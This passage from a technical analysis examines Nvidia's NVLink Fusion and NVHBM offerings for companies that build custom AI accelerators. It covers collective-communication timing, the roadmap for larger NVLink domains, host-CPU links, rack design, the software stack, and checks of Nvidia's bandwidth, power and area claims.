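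At the lowered speed of 1.5 terabytes per second in each direction, the ring takes 1.31 milliseconds and the switches take 0.68 milliseconds. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* gives the scale-out network's speed as 1.6 terabits per second for each GPU, and at that speed the ring takes 9.9 milliseconds.

All these times exclude latency and software overhead. At an assumed microsecond per step, the ring's 142 steps would add 0.14 milliseconds, which is tolerable for a gigabyte but far too slow for the 16-kilobyte sums of tensor parallelism. Software therefore uses other methods for small sums, and their speeds vary. *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026) timed sums on a GB200 NVL72 with groups of 2 to 64 GPUs, and at some message sizes its own routines beat all five existing implementations tested. The switches were the same throughout, so a customer's software team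 can also make these sums faster or slower.

The switches can do just enough arithmetic to keep up with the links. Each fifth-generation switch can perform 3.6 trillion operations per second, or about 65 trillion for all 18. The 72 accelerators together send about 65 trillion bytes per second, so the switches can do one addition for every byte that arrives, which is what summing 8-bit numbers requires. The sixth generation would double both figures at its announced speed.

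SHARP also explains two of Nvidia's more confusing figures. The company's slides list 260 terabytes per second for all-reduce on the fifth-generation rack, twice the 130 listed for all-to-all. The links are no faster during an all-reduce, so Nvidia is presumably counting the saved traffic as extra bandwidth. The company also claims "4x bandwidth efficiency" for sixth-generation switches that use SHARP with 8-bit numbers. It gives no baseline, but summing values in the switch halves the traffic, and using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones halves it again, for a fourfold reduction. The 8-bit numbers are less precise, so customers would have to check that their models remain accurate enough.

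### Evidence for larger domains

On its developer blog, Nvidia compared three groups of its own GPUs at the same NVLink speed, plotting throughput per watt against latency. The first group had four GPUs wired directly to one another, the second had eight joined by switches, and the third had 72. Performance improved at each step. The move from four to eight changed both the group size and the wiring, so their effects can't be separated. The move from eight to 72 is therefore better evidence that large domains improve performance.

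Like Nvidia's DeepSeek-V4-Pro chart, the comparison does not show how much a custom accelerator would gain. An XPU's data takes the longer path through the chiplet, and its software is new, whereas Nvidia has tuned its own for years. A chip that takes twice as long to do its calculations also has more time to overlap data transfers with them, so it would benefit less from a faster network.

In its technical post, Nvidia also claims that NVLink delivers up to 2.3 times the throughput of "leading off-the-shelf" Ethernet when large mixture-of-experts models generate text. Nvidia again does not name the Ethernet product, and one of the models, with two trillion parameters, existed only in simulation.

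Raffi and colleagues provide a more independent test. Most of them work at universities and research centers, although one is from Nvidia. They ran the communication patterns of AI training on a GB300 NVL72, an older eight-GPU server and several supercomputers. Their benchmark sends real data over the network but replaces the calculations with pauses as long as the calculations should take.

In data parallelism, where every GPU trains a full copy of the model and all of them add up their results, the NVLink rack's efficiency fell to between 80% and 85% at 32 to 64 GPUs, while the eight-GPU server stayed above 99%. The researchers suspect that the newer GPUs calculate so fast that little of the communication can happen during the calculation. On the supercomputers, which rely on scale-out networks beyond a few GPUs, the same method lost 10% to 30% of its efficiency with each doubling of the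 GPU count, and in some cases it fell below 50% at 64 GPUs.

In some configurations, the GPUs in the NVLink rack spent 41% to 58% of their time on communication. The share would probably be lower in real training, because the benchmark assumes that the GPUs calculate at the peak speed on their data sheets. When the researchers ran one workload in PyTorch, a standard AI framework, on a different machine, it took about 2.5 times as long as in the benchmark. But the general finding that communication takes a large share of GPU time seems sound, and it applies to any fast accelerator, including a custom one.

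Nvidia's communication library normally occupies some of the GPU's compute cores while it moves data. *Zero-SM NCCL* reports that a version leaving those cores free was at least as fast for large transfers on eight-GPU servers. This is encouraging for XPU designers who plan to let only DMA engines reach remote memory.

### The roadmap to 1,152

NVLink domains grew from eight GPUs in 2018 to 72 in 2024. Nvidia plans much larger ones, but the numbers in their names have changed meaning. In 2025 Nvidia counted the compute dies inside each GPU package. heise online's *Kyber Rack* explains that "NVL576" then meant 144 GPUs with four dies each. Nvidia now counts packages, so "NVL576" means 576 GPUs, in eight racks. For the same reason, Nvidia renamed the Vera Rubin NVL144 the NVL72.

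The table uses the current names. It combines the estimates of Patel and colleagues from March 2026 with reports on Nvidia's announcements.

| System | Accelerators | Scale-up links | GPU generation and date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200 and GB300 NVL72 | 72 in one rack | Copper | Blackwell, from 2024 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 in one rack | Copper | Rubin, 2026 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 144 in one "Kyber" rack | Copper | Rubin Ultra, 2027 |
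| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 576 in eight racks of 72 | Copper within racks, optical between them | Rubin Ultra, probably in test volumes |
| NVL1152 | 1,152 in eight Kyber racks | Optical between racks, undecided within them | Feynman, 2028 |

The dates for the larger domains are uncertain. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*, reported in July that Huang had not addressed rumors that the 144-GPU rack would be delayed from 2027 to 2028. The NVLink Fusion page gives no date for the 1,152-accelerator domain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* lists Feynman for 2028 alongside Rosa, the host processor in MediaTek's announcement, so MediaTek's first customers may arrive at about the same time as the larger domains. Amazon has promised a Trainium4 domain the same size as Nvidia's NVL1152 for 2027, so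 if both companies keep to their dates, Amazon cannot be waiting for NVL1152.

The number of ports on each switch limits how many accelerators a single layer of switches can connect, because every switch needs a port for every accelerator. Patel and colleagues describe a seventh-generation switch with 144 ports, exactly enough for the Kyber rack. Joining two such racks in a single layer would require switches with more ports, or accelerators would have to share links. Larger systems add a second layer of switches, so data going to another rack crosses three switches instead of one. To keep full speed, the network also needs three switch ports for every accelerator link rather than one. The Decoder reports that Nvidia has built a working 576-GPU prototype called Polyphe. Patel and colleagues thought an earlier design of this kind cost too much to sell, largely because of its plug-in optical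 modules.

Speed per accelerator may not grow as planned either. In its 2025 slides, Nvidia promised 5.4 terabytes per second (TB/s) per GPU in the seventh generation and 1,500 TB/s for a Kyber rack. The prototype that Patel and colleagues describe has 3.6 TB/s per GPU, or 518 TB/s for the rack. They suspect that the final switch will have twice the bandwidth their supply-chain sources describe, but even that would leave the rack well short of 1,500 TB/s.

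### Where the design breaks

Copper links work only over short distances, so the whole domain has to fit in a small space, which also concentrates its power and heat. Patel and colleagues think Nvidia is close to the greatest density that copper allows. In the Kyber rack, even the path from the switch chips to the connecting board is too long for ordinary circuit-board wiring, so Nvidia uses short cables instead.

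A broken link or a missing switch tray removes only part of an accelerator's bandwidth. Each accelerator in a sixth-generation rack has 36 links, so losing one reduces its bandwidth by about 3%. If a technician pulls out a switch tray, every accelerator loses four links, or 11% of its bandwidth. Nvidia says the sixth generation lets operators replace trays while the rack is running and automatically reroutes traffic around faults. A fault that slows one accelerator can still slow others, because accelerators that work in step all wait for the slowest one. How smoothly an XPU handles a lost link will also depend on the customer's own driver.

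Losing an accelerator is worse because the part of the model it holds is also lost. The software then has to reload that part elsewhere and restart the interrupted work. An operator can run a job on 64 accelerators and keep eight as spares, but that leaves a ninth of an expensive rack idle.

Some work does not fit in one domain and has to be split across several racks. Sums still work fairly well this way. In the gigabyte example, the accelerators in each rack can first add up their data over NVLink. Each accelerator then has only one block of 14 megabytes to exchange with its counterparts in other racks, which takes no more than 0.14 milliseconds even at scale-out speed. Engineers can also give each rack a different set of layers, so that each rack only has to send the results of its last layer to the next.

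Expert parallelism has no equally good remedy. If the experts are spread evenly over two racks, half of the traffic crosses a network that is nine times slower, and each exchange takes about four and a half times as long as inside one rack. The owner of a model that needs 80 accelerators might therefore do better to compress it until it fits in a 72-accelerator domain.

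## The host processor, rack and software around the accelerator

An accelerator can't provide a service alone, even with a working NVLink connection, because it has no operating system. A host processor, an ordinary CPU, boots the machine, reads the model from storage, copies it into HBM and sends the accelerator instructions. It then receives users' requests, groups them and sends back the answers. For AI agents, CPUs also run the programs and tools that the model calls. In the rack that Nvidia offers to XPU makers, one CPU serves two XPUs, so 72 XPUs need 36 CPUs.

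### NVLink-C2C or PCIe

An XPU can connect to its host through NVLink-C2C or PCIe. NVLink-C2C connects the two chips directly, without a switch. It carried 900 gigabytes per second in Nvidia's Grace CPU, according to Nvidia's NVLink Fusion launch announcement. The second version, in Grace's successor Vera, carries 1.8 terabytes per second. Both figures are totals for the two directions.

Nvidia advertises the second version as seven times faster, and 3DTested's *Nvidia unveils details of new 88-core Vera CPUs* gives PCIe 6.0 as the baseline. The ratio is correct for one 16-lane PCIe link, the usual width for an accelerator, which carries 128 gigabytes per second in each direction. But 1.8 terabytes per second is the total for a whole CPU, in both directions combined. When two XPUs share it equally, each has 450 gigabytes per second in each direction, three and a half times what its own PCIe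 link would provide.

In August 2026 Nvidia wrote that NVLink-C2C has up to six times the energy efficiency of "a PCIe interface". On its product page, Nvidia gives the baseline as a PCIe Gen 6 PHY (the circuit that drives the signals) on its own chips, and adds that C2C is up to 3.5 times as efficient in its use of chip area. The comparison covers only the interface circuit, and another company's PCIe circuit might do better or worse.

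Nvidia does not give the power saving in watts. If the PCIe circuit used 6 picojoules per bit, an assumed round number, moving 1.8 terabytes per second would take 86 watts, compared with 14 watts for C2C. Across 36 CPUs, the difference would be 2.6 kilowatts, less than 2% of the 144 kilowatts that 72 accelerators draw at 2,000 watts each. The saving would be smaller when the links are not full.

### Sharing memory with the host

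The stronger argument for C2C is that the CPU and the accelerator can read and write each other's memory directly, while the hardware keeps their copies consistent. Over ordinary PCIe, software usually copies data between them and has to track which copy is current. C2C keeps memory coherent only between a CPU and the accelerators attached to it, not across all 72 accelerators in the rack.

Nvidia's 2025 slides describe shared memory in detail only for a custom CPU paired with Nvidia GPUs. The CPU and GPUs each follow their own rules for the order in which reads and writes take effect, and all can perform atomic operations. Nvidia also promises a coherent connection for custom silicon, but a custom accelerator (XPU) benefits only if its designers build caches and memory ports that support the coherence protocol.

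Shared memory lets the accelerator store data that does not fit in its HBM. By Nvidia's specifications, a Vera CPU can have 1.5 terabytes of memory, three times the combined HBM of two accelerators with 250 gigabytes each. But the link would limit an XPU that reads its HBM at 8 terabytes per second to about one eighteenth of that speed when it reads host memory. Host memory is therefore better suited to data the XPU will not need for a while than to parameters it needs for every token.

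Suppose an agent waits ten seconds for a test program to finish. Meanwhile, its conversation record occupies 10 gigabytes of HBM that could serve other users. Moving the record to the host takes 22 milliseconds over C2C and 78 milliseconds over PCIe. Both times are short compared with the wait, so C2C's higher speed helps mainly when the system moves records very often or when the XPU reads host memory without copying the data first.

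Both PCIe and C2C have ample bandwidth for the host's routine work. An accelerator producing 5,000 tokens a second sends the host 20 kilobytes per second, at four bytes per token. A customer whose models and conversations fit in HBM could reasonably choose PCIe, which nearly every server CPU already has. PCIe also allows more distance between the chips. C2C is a short-range link for chips on one board or in one package, so engineers who use it must fix the ratio of CPUs to accelerators when they design the board.

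C2C also takes more design work. Nvidia has offered it to other companies since 2022, with support for Arm's CHI protocol and for CXL, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces NVLink Fusion*. By the May 2025 launch, no other company had announced a chip that used it. At that launch, CRN reported, Nvidia director Dion Harris said the NVLink Fusion chiplet would give an XPU access to both the NVLink switches and C2C. Nvidia has since listed C2C separately, as a circuit design to integrate. An XPU maker will therefore probably have to put C2C on its own silicon, using a version that suits its manufacturing process.

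### Vera, Rosa and other CPUs

Vera has 88 Nvidia-designed, Arm-based cores and up to 1.2 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. Its PCIe lanes, up to 96 of them, can connect network cards, storage or an XPU without C2C. In October, Roach (2026) reported in *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt deployment* that Oracle's cloud already offers Vera without GPUs. An XPU team could therefore test much of its host software on Vera before its own chip exists.

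Much less information is available about Rosa, the CPU in MediaTek's announcement. In July, Miller (2026) reported in *NVIDIA Adds Rosa CPU, Rigel Core to its Roadmap* that Nvidia had confirmed Rosa as Vera's successor, with a new core called Rigel. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Fast-Forwarded Co-Packaged Optics Five Years Ahead of Schedule* gives an expected date of 2028 but no specifications. MediaTek's customers will need the details of Rosa's C2C link well before then, and will presumably get them under a confidentiality agreement.

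### Which processors can go together

When Nvidia launched NVLink Fusion in May 2025, it described two combinations: its GPUs with a custom CPU, or its CPUs with a custom XPU. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Announces NVLink Fusion* reported that a customer could not replace both the Nvidia CPU and the Nvidia GPU. It attributed the limit to licensing, because the CPU takes no part in NVLink and the technology would work without an Nvidia CPU. The Next Platform's *Nvidia Licenses NVLink Memory Ports To CPU And Accelerator Makers* gave the same interpretation of the rule. Harris left more room for change, calling the two combinations "a starting point".

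Nvidia soon dropped the restriction. Its slides from August 2025 show a rack in which the CPU is "Vera/Custom" and the accelerator "Rubin/XPU", and a later Nvidia technical post explicitly lists a custom CPU with a custom XPU. In December 2025 Nvidia announced such a pairing, of Amazon's Graviton CPU and Trainium4 accelerator.

A customer can therefore now combine its own CPU with its own XPU. In the MediaTek release, Nvidia describes C2C as a link between XPUs, Rosa CPUs "and other compatible processors", but doesn't define "compatible". In its September 2026 post about d-Matrix, Nvidia names Arm, x86 and RISC-V, which covers nearly all server CPUs. But it describes them as working "alongside NVIDIA GPUs", so a customer should check that its chosen CPU also works with an XPU. According to ServeTheHome, Arm is adapting its chip-to-chip interface to NVLink Fusion, which should help companies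 that design Arm CPUs.

Companies can make very different choices about the hardware around the accelerator. Amazon wrote in August 2026 that its Trainium systems with NVLink Fusion use its own Nitro system, which handles security and virtualization, and its own network, the Elastic Fabric Adapter. D-Matrix, a much smaller company, plans to use Nvidia's CPUs, network cards and Ethernet switches along with NVLink.

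Other companies may not get the same terms as Amazon, which committed in the same announcement to deploying another 2 million Nvidia GPUs. Amazon's latest description of Trainium4 mentions only NeuronLink, so the Amazon case is better evidence of what Nvidia permits than of what works.

### The MGX rack

MGX is Nvidia's modular rack and server design. Nvidia has published it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares hardware designs. In the NVL72 version, the compute and switch trays slide into the rack. Each compute tray contains two boards, each with one CPU and two accelerators.

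The boards also connect to networks outside the rack. Network cards carry "east-west" traffic to accelerators in other racks. A data processing unit (DPU), which is a network card with its own processor cores, handles "north-south" traffic to storage and users. Its cores can encrypt data or manage storage so that the host CPU doesn't have to.

The copper spine, a bundle of cables behind the trays, connects the accelerators to the NVLink switches. Connectors at the back of each tray plug into the spine when a technician slides the tray in. An XPU maker can change much of the board, but those connectors must still line up with the spine.

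Power shelves convert the building's supply to direct current and feed it into a busbar, a thick metal conductor that runs the height of the rack. At about 50 volts, a common level in such racks, delivering 144 kilowatts requires 2,880 amperes. Nvidia's suppliers are working on 800-volt designs, which would need 180 amperes for the same power and therefore much less copper.

Nearly all of that power turns into heat. A cold plate, a metal block with channels for liquid, sits on each hot chip. Pipes called manifolds distribute the liquid to the trays, and a coolant distribution unit pumps it and removes the heat. Four 2,000-watt accelerators need about 11 liters of water a minute if the water warms by 10 degrees Celsius. Nvidia's reference compute trays have no fans, internal cables or hoses, and a technician can remove one while the rest of the rack keeps running.

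However, an XPU maker can't just put its chip in a GPU's place. An XPU has its own size, height, power connections and hot spots, so it needs its own board and probably its own cold plate. The rack also limits each tray's power and cooling. A customer that plans to use MGX should settle the chip's size, power and cooling requirements before it finishes the package, since a package that is too large or too hot would cancel much of the benefit of a ready-made rack.

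### Which parts a customer can replace

The 2025 slides show a custom alternative for every layer of the system except the NVLink switch. The XPU must also include Nvidia's chiplet.

| Part | Nvidia's version | Can an XPU customer replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Connection to NVLink | NVLink Fusion chiplet | No |
| Scale-up switches | NVLink switch | No |
| Host processor | Vera, later Rosa | Yes, with a compatible CPU |
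| Link to the host | NVLink-C2C | Yes, with PCIe |
| Network cards and DPUs | ConnectX and BlueField | Yes |
| Scale-out switches | Spectrum-X Ethernet or Quantum-X InfiniBand | Yes |
| Rack, power and cooling | MGX | Yes in principle, with much new engineering |
| Data center management software | Mission Control | Yes |

At launch, the requirements for network parts were the least clear, and The Next Platform presumed that customers had to use Nvidia's. Nvidia later said in a technical post that they can use "any NIC, DPU, or scale-out switch" (a NIC is a network card). Amazon already uses its own network cards in systems built around Nvidia's GPUs. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reported on 1 December that Amazon's new Vera Rubin servers use its seventh-generation Nitro card. The card carries up to 1.6 terabits per second, the same speed that Nvidia's roadmap lists for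 ConnectX-9.

Nvidia says that adopters can use "as little or much of the platform as they want", which makes the rack optional in principle, but its switch trays and copper spine fit the MGX rack. A company that wanted a different rack would have to design new cabling, which would be difficult because copper can barely carry the signals across the MGX rack.

All these statements come from marketing material, not license terms, but they mark a large change from the launch, when every board had to contain an Nvidia CPU or GPU. Now the only Nvidia silicon on a board may be the chiplets inside the XPU packages.

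### From power-on to the first sum

Nvidia and the XPU maker both supply software. The slides list the components and show where they run, and the components' functions suggest roughly how a rack starts up.

A small management controller turns on each compute tray, and Nvidia's firmware starts the NVLink Fusion chiplets. The host CPU then boots and loads the XPU driver, which the operating system uses to control the accelerator. The XPU maker has to write this driver, but Nvidia supplies a "bridge library" that sits between the driver and the chiplet, presumably so that the driver can configure the NVLink ports without containing all the details of how they work.

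Nvidia's fabric manager runs on the switch trays. It finds the working accelerators and links, sets up address ranges for the accelerators' memory, and loads routes into the switches so that one accelerator's requests can reach another's memory. It can also partition the rack so that, for example, an operator could give 64 accelerators to one user and eight to another, and keep each group out of the other's memory. XPU makers can extend Nvidia's memory-management interfaces if their chips handle memory differently from a GPU.

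A running AI program needs software for collective operations, such as sums across accelerators. Nvidia provides the open-source Nvidia Collective Communication Library (NCCL), which works with PyTorch and with vLLM and SGLang, two programs that serve models to users. When PyTorch requests a sum, NCCL searches a map of the available links and chooses a method, such as passing data around a ring or adding it in the switches.

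Nvidia's design for XPUs keeps this common core and adds a hardware abstraction layer, a set of functions that each kind of chip implements differently. To move a block of data, the GPU layer can start a small program on the GPU's cores, while an XPU layer might start a DMA engine. The slides show a similar pair of layers in the fabric management software.

The XPU maker thus gets NCCL's methods and its connections to the frameworks, but not all of its tuning, because Nvidia has spent ten years adjusting the library to its own GPUs. The message size at which one method becomes faster than another depends on how quickly a chip can start a transfer and add numbers, so the XPU team will have to measure those sizes again. A company with its own communication library could probably adapt that instead, because the chiplet supports ordinary reads, writes and atomic operations.

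Nvidia also offers software for running whole data centers. Dynamo can divide the work of answering a request among machines, and NIXL moves the data between them. Mission Control configures and monitors the cluster, but none of these programs does the model's arithmetic on the XPU.

### What the customer still has to write

Connecting an XPU to NVLink does not let it run CUDA programs. The compiler for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, produces instructions for Nvidia's GPU cores, and an XPU's cores use different instructions. NVLink only moves data between chips. In its technical post, Nvidia offers its hundreds of CUDA-X libraries for systems that combine a custom CPU with Nvidia GPUs, but makes no such offer for XPUs.

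Besides the driver, the customer or a contractor has to supply at least:

- A compiler, which turns a model into instructions for the XPU. It decides, for example, which data to keep in on-chip memory and which to fetch from HBM.
- Kernels, the small programs for individual operations such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Engineers often write the most important ones by hand, because a general compiler rarely uses the hardware as well.
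- Framework support, so that a model written in PyTorch runs on the XPU without a rewrite. Serving programs such as vLLM need similar work.
- Debugging and profiling tools, which show programmers why a model gives wrong answers or runs slowly on the chip.

Poor software can waste more performance than a good network adds. If the kernels reach 40% of the chip's peak speed when 80% is possible, calculations take twice as long, and a faster link can't make up for that. Software development also continues after the chip is finished, since new models bring new operations and each one may need a new kernel.

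Nvidia's descriptions of the customer's work tend to leave out the compiler and kernels. Its August 2026 blog post says that XPU teams underestimate interfaces, networks, trays, racks, security, storage and suppliers. Nvidia's Jesse Clayton gave a similar list in Seoul that November, as 안, 박 and 권 (2026) reported in *SKT, 엔비디아 GPU·리벨리온 NPU 결합⋯"소버린 AI 토큰 공급"(종합)*, and said that making the chip is only a small part of the job. He was probably right about the amount of work, but both lists consist mainly of things that Nvidia and its partners sell. The MediaTek release does not mention a compiler or kernels either.

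Amazon is better prepared than most customers because it has spent years on this software. In *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) recall their earlier judgment that Amazon's Trainium2 effort was on the way to competing in chips, systems, compilers and frameworks. A company designing its first XPU with MediaTek would have to build or hire a compiler team, and should do so long before tape-out. Compiler engineers can then run early code on a simulator of the chip and find problems in time for the designers to fix them, for instance by adding on-chip memory that a common operation needs.

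## Nvidia's custom memory for other companies' accelerators

With NVHBM, announced on 26 August 2026, Nvidia also offers to design the connection between a customer's compute die and its memory. In ordinary HBM, two companies share this work. According to Counterpoint Research's *The $Trillion Bottleneck* (2026), the memory maker usually supplies the stack of memory dies and the base die under it, while the accelerator's designer supplies the memory controller and the PHY, the circuit that drives the signals.

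### How ordinary HBM works

HBM is a form of DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away. The memory controller has to refresh every row of cells many times a second to preserve the data. It also turns each request into commands for the memory. To read 128 bytes, it works out which die and row hold them, opens the row, reads the right columns and closes the row again. Opening a row takes much longer than reading from an open one, so a good controller groups requests for the same row.

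The commands and data cross an interface that JEDEC, the industry body for memory standards, has defined in detail so that an accelerator can use stacks from different makers. JEDEC's HBM4 standard of April 2025 specifies 2,048 data connections, grouped into 32 channels of 64. Each connection runs at up to 8 gigabits per second, for a total of up to 2 terabytes per second. Nvidia's sixth-generation NVLink was designed to carry nearly as much in each direction over 72 pairs of wires.

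Slow connections need only simple circuits, but each needs its own driver and its own contact under the die. Contacts shrink much more slowly than transistors. An accelerator with eight HBM4 stacks has to fit 16,384 data connections along the edges of its compute silicon. Marvell, which sells an alternative, estimates that HBM can account for 25% of the space in an XPU and 40% of its total cost.

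### What Nvidia changes

Nvidia designs the base die under the memory stack, and the memory makers build it to order. Nvidia puts its own memory controller in this die and replaces the standard interface with a narrower, faster link. The compute die only has to send a request such as "read 128 bytes at this address", and the controller opens the row and fetches the data. Nvidia has not published the message format, but this division of work follows from the controller's location in the base die.

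*NVHBM is not a memory revolution* (Weng, 2026) calls the product an extension of existing custom HBM. The stack still contains DRAM, and moving the controller does not make DRAM cells faster. If NVHBM delivers more bandwidth than a standard stack, the memory dies have to supply the extra data, so that part of Nvidia's promise also depends on the memory makers.

The new arrangement has some likely drawbacks. In NVHBM, the controller sits directly under the DRAM and heats it. Hot DRAM leaks charge faster, so it needs refreshing more often. Packing data for a fast link and unpacking it at the other end also takes time. Nvidia gives no figure for either effect.

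The customer also loses the chance to adapt the memory controller to its own workload. A recommendation system makes many small, scattered reads, whereas a language model reads long runs of parameters, so the best order for serving memory requests differs. With ordinary HBM, a customer can design its own controller or license one from a supplier such as Cadence or Synopsys. With NVHBM, it gets Nvidia's controller, and Nvidia will probably prioritize its own future GPUs, since it plans to use the same technology in them.

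### Nvidia's claims and the missing baseline

Nvidia compares NVHBM with standard HBM4E, the faster successor to HBM4. In its announcement and on its technical blog, it claims:

- up to 30% more bandwidth per stack
- 15% lower HBM power
- up to 67% less area for the PHY and its supporting circuits
- up to 25% more compute area in some places, and up to 30% in others
- 30% higher overall performance per XPU

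Counterpoint Research objects that HBM4E was not shipping when Nvidia made these comparisons, and that Nvidia disclosed no baseline. In its view, outsiders can check only the 67% figure, because it follows from the number of connections. TechRadar's *Nvidia unveils custom high-bandwidth memory promising higher bandwidth and lower power use* describes the figures as measurements against HBM4E samples, but Nvidia mentions no such test in either post.

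The baseline matters because the speed of "standard HBM4E" varies. *NVIDIA-minősítést kapott a Samsung HBM4E memóriája* (2026), HardverFokusz's Hungarian summary of a Korean newspaper report, gives 14 gigabits per second per connection for Samsung's version, or 3.6 terabytes per second per stack, and says the design can reach 16 gigabits. SK hynix's samples reach 16 gigabits, according to Evertiq's *SK hynix ships samples of 12-layer next-gen HBM4E* (2026). At the standard width of 2,048 connections, that is 4.1 terabytes per second.

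If Nvidia measured its 30% gain from the 14-gigabit speed, NVHBM would reach about 4.7 terabytes per second, only 14% more than a stack running at 16 gigabits. If Nvidia measured from the 16-gigabit speed, NVHBM would reach 5.3 terabytes per second. A customer comparing offers should therefore ask for the bandwidth in terabytes per second rather than a percentage gain.

The power claim is similarly unclear because Nvidia doesn't say at what bandwidth it compares the two memories. If NVHBM uses 15% less power while moving 30% more data, the energy per bit falls by about 35% (0.85 / 1.30 ≈ 0.65). If the 15% saving applies at equal bandwidth, running NVHBM at its full bandwidth could take about 10% more power than standard HBM4E (0.85 × 1.30 = 1.105), so a customer couldn't get the full bandwidth and the power saving at the same time.

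### How much area the customer gains

The 67% reduction in area is plausible, because fewer connections need fewer contacts and drivers. But the check that Counterpoint Research suggests is only partial, since Nvidia calls its link "narrower" without giving the width. If area depended only on the number of connections, a 67% reduction would leave about 680 of the 2,048. Each remaining connection would need to run at about 55 gigabits per second for the link to carry 4.7 terabytes per second. That is four times the speed of Samsung's connections but within the range of the fastest links between dies in one package.

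The resulting gain in compute area depends on how much of the die the memory circuits occupied before. If they took up 27% of an 800-square-millimeter die, or 216 square millimeters, cutting that by 67% would free about 145 square millimeters. That is about 25% of the 584 square millimeters left for everything else. The gain would be 30% if the memory circuits filled 31% of the die, and about 12% if they filled only 15%.

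Nvidia's figures of 25% and 30% could therefore describe two different chips, or one could refer to package area and the other to die area. Nvidia doesn't explain the difference. It also claims that simpler wiring between the dies gives "up to 80% more usable silicon across the entire layout", but doesn't say what counts as usable or what the layout includes, so the figure is little help in planning a chip.

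The freed area is valuable because it is on the most expensive silicon in the package, and the customer doesn't have to use it for arithmetic. A shorter memory interface also leaves more room along the edge of the compute die, which the NVLink Fusion chiplet and the HBM stacks have to share.

### Checking the 15,000 extra accelerators

Nvidia says the power saving makes room for up to 15,000 more XPUs in a 1-gigawatt data center, at 2,000 watts per XPU. At that power, one gigawatt can run 500,000 XPUs. Running 515,000 would require each to use no more than about 1,942 watts, or 58 watts less.

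If those 58 watts are 15% of the HBM power, the HBM in each XPU uses about 390 watts, or a fifth of the total. For an accelerator with eight stacks, that is a plausible 49 watts per stack, so the claim is at least internally consistent.

The calculation assumes the XPUs use the whole gigawatt, but a data center also has to power its CPUs, switches and cooling. Assuming the XPUs get 70% of the power, the site starts with 350,000 of them and has room for about 10,500 more, which is still a 3% gain. That gain would disappear if NVHBM could not provide lower power and higher bandwidth at the same time.

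### Checking the 30% overall gain

Nvidia says 30% more bandwidth, 25% more die area and 15% less HBM power together make each XPU 30% faster. It does not name a model or describe a test, but a simple calculation shows what kind of work could gain that much.

An accelerator is usually waiting either for data from memory or for its arithmetic units to finish. When it generates text for a few users, it reads many parameters and does little arithmetic with each, so reading from memory takes longer than the arithmetic. In training, or when it serves many users at once, it uses each parameter for many tokens, so the arithmetic takes longer.

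Let m be the share of running time in which memory is the limit, with arithmetic the limit in the rest. The memory part runs 1.30 times as fast with NVHBM. Suppose that the arithmetic part runs 1.25 times as fast, because the designer fills all the extra area with compute units and they work as well as the old ones. Then:

speedup = 1 / (m/1.30 + (1 − m)/1.25)

The result is 1.25 if arithmetic is always the limit, 1.27 with an even split, 1.295 if memory is the limit 90% of the time, and 1.30 if memory always is. The 30% gain therefore requires either work that depends almost wholly on memory or some contribution from the power saving. The blog's other area figure, 30%, would give 1.30 for any mix, but Nvidia cites 25% when it explains the overall gain.

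The power saving could close the gap in theory. If the XPU used its spare 58 watts to run 3% faster throughout, the even split would give 1.31. The operator could not then use the same watts for 15,000 more XPUs, so adding the two benefits together would count the same power twice.

Power is another reason to doubt the 1.25 figure. More compute units need more power unless they run more slowly. If the original units use 1,200 of the XPU's 2,000 watts (again an assumption), adding 25% more would take another 300 watts, five times what the memory saves. The customer would have to accept a hotter chip, or lower the clock speed and give up part of the gain.

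The formula also leaves out time spent waiting for other accelerators, which better memory does not shorten. If this waiting takes 20% of the running time and everything else runs 1.30 times as fast, the overall speedup is 1.23. For most customers, a gain of 20% to 25% would be a good result.

The benefit is clearest in text generation for a single user. In the earlier example of a trillion-parameter model on four accelerators, 30% more bandwidth would raise the limit from 32 tokens a second to about 42.

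### Marvell's earlier design

Marvell announced a very similar design in December 2024, twenty months before Nvidia. Marvell (2024) described a design that connects the compute dies to the HBM base dies with a faster serial link and moves some of the memory's supporting circuits into the base die. The table compares the two companies' claims.

| | Marvell, December 2024 | Nvidia, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
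| Baseline | Standard HBM interfaces | Standard HBM4E |
| Bandwidth per stack | No figure | Up to 30% more |
| Power | Up to 70% less for the interface | 15% less for the HBM |
| Area freed | Up to 25% | Up to 25% or 30% |
| Number of stacks | Up to 33% more | No figure |
| Memory makers | Micron, Samsung, SK hynix | Not named |

The power figures are consistent if the interface accounts for about 21% of HBM power, because cutting interface power by 70% would then cut HBM power by about 15%. Marvell's figure for stacks means, for example, that a package could hold eight stacks instead of six, which would raise its memory from 288 to 384 gigabytes at 48 gigabytes per stack.

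Counterpoint Research considers the two architectures the same and says that Marvell specified its version in more detail. But Marvell initially disclosed no details, according to Tom's Hardware's *Marvell develops custom HBM memory solutions*, which also said the design would be outside the JEDEC standard, at least at first.

The companies differ more clearly in how they sell custom memory. Marvell offers to adapt the memory to each chip. A small accelerator for a city data center might need low power and low cost, while one for a large training cluster might need as much bandwidth as possible. Nvidia is establishing what it calls "a standard NVHBM implementation", which several memory makers will offer to all NVLink Fusion customers. NVHBM is custom in that it differs from JEDEC's standard, but a customer may have little say in its design.

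A single design can still be better value because memory makers have more reason to build a base die that Nvidia's GPUs will also use, and each customer pays for less testing. Nvidia also has a named partner and a rack to go with the memory, which is why Counterpoint Research concludes that the distribution is new but the technology is not.

JEDEC is also working on a narrower interface. Its planned SPHBM4 standard puts ordinary HBM4 memory dies on a new base die with fewer connections, so the stack can sit on a cheaper, standard package material. SPHBM4 serves a different purpose from NVHBM, but it shows that a narrower interface does not have to be proprietary.

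### Who will make it, and when

Nvidia does not name the memory makers, referring only to "leading memory partners". Counterpoint Research expects all three big HBM makers, which already supply Nvidia, to build the base die. The Next Web's *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race* cites analysts' estimates that SK hynix has 60% to 70% of the HBM4 volume for Vera Rubin and Samsung 25% to 30%, with Micron supplying the rest.

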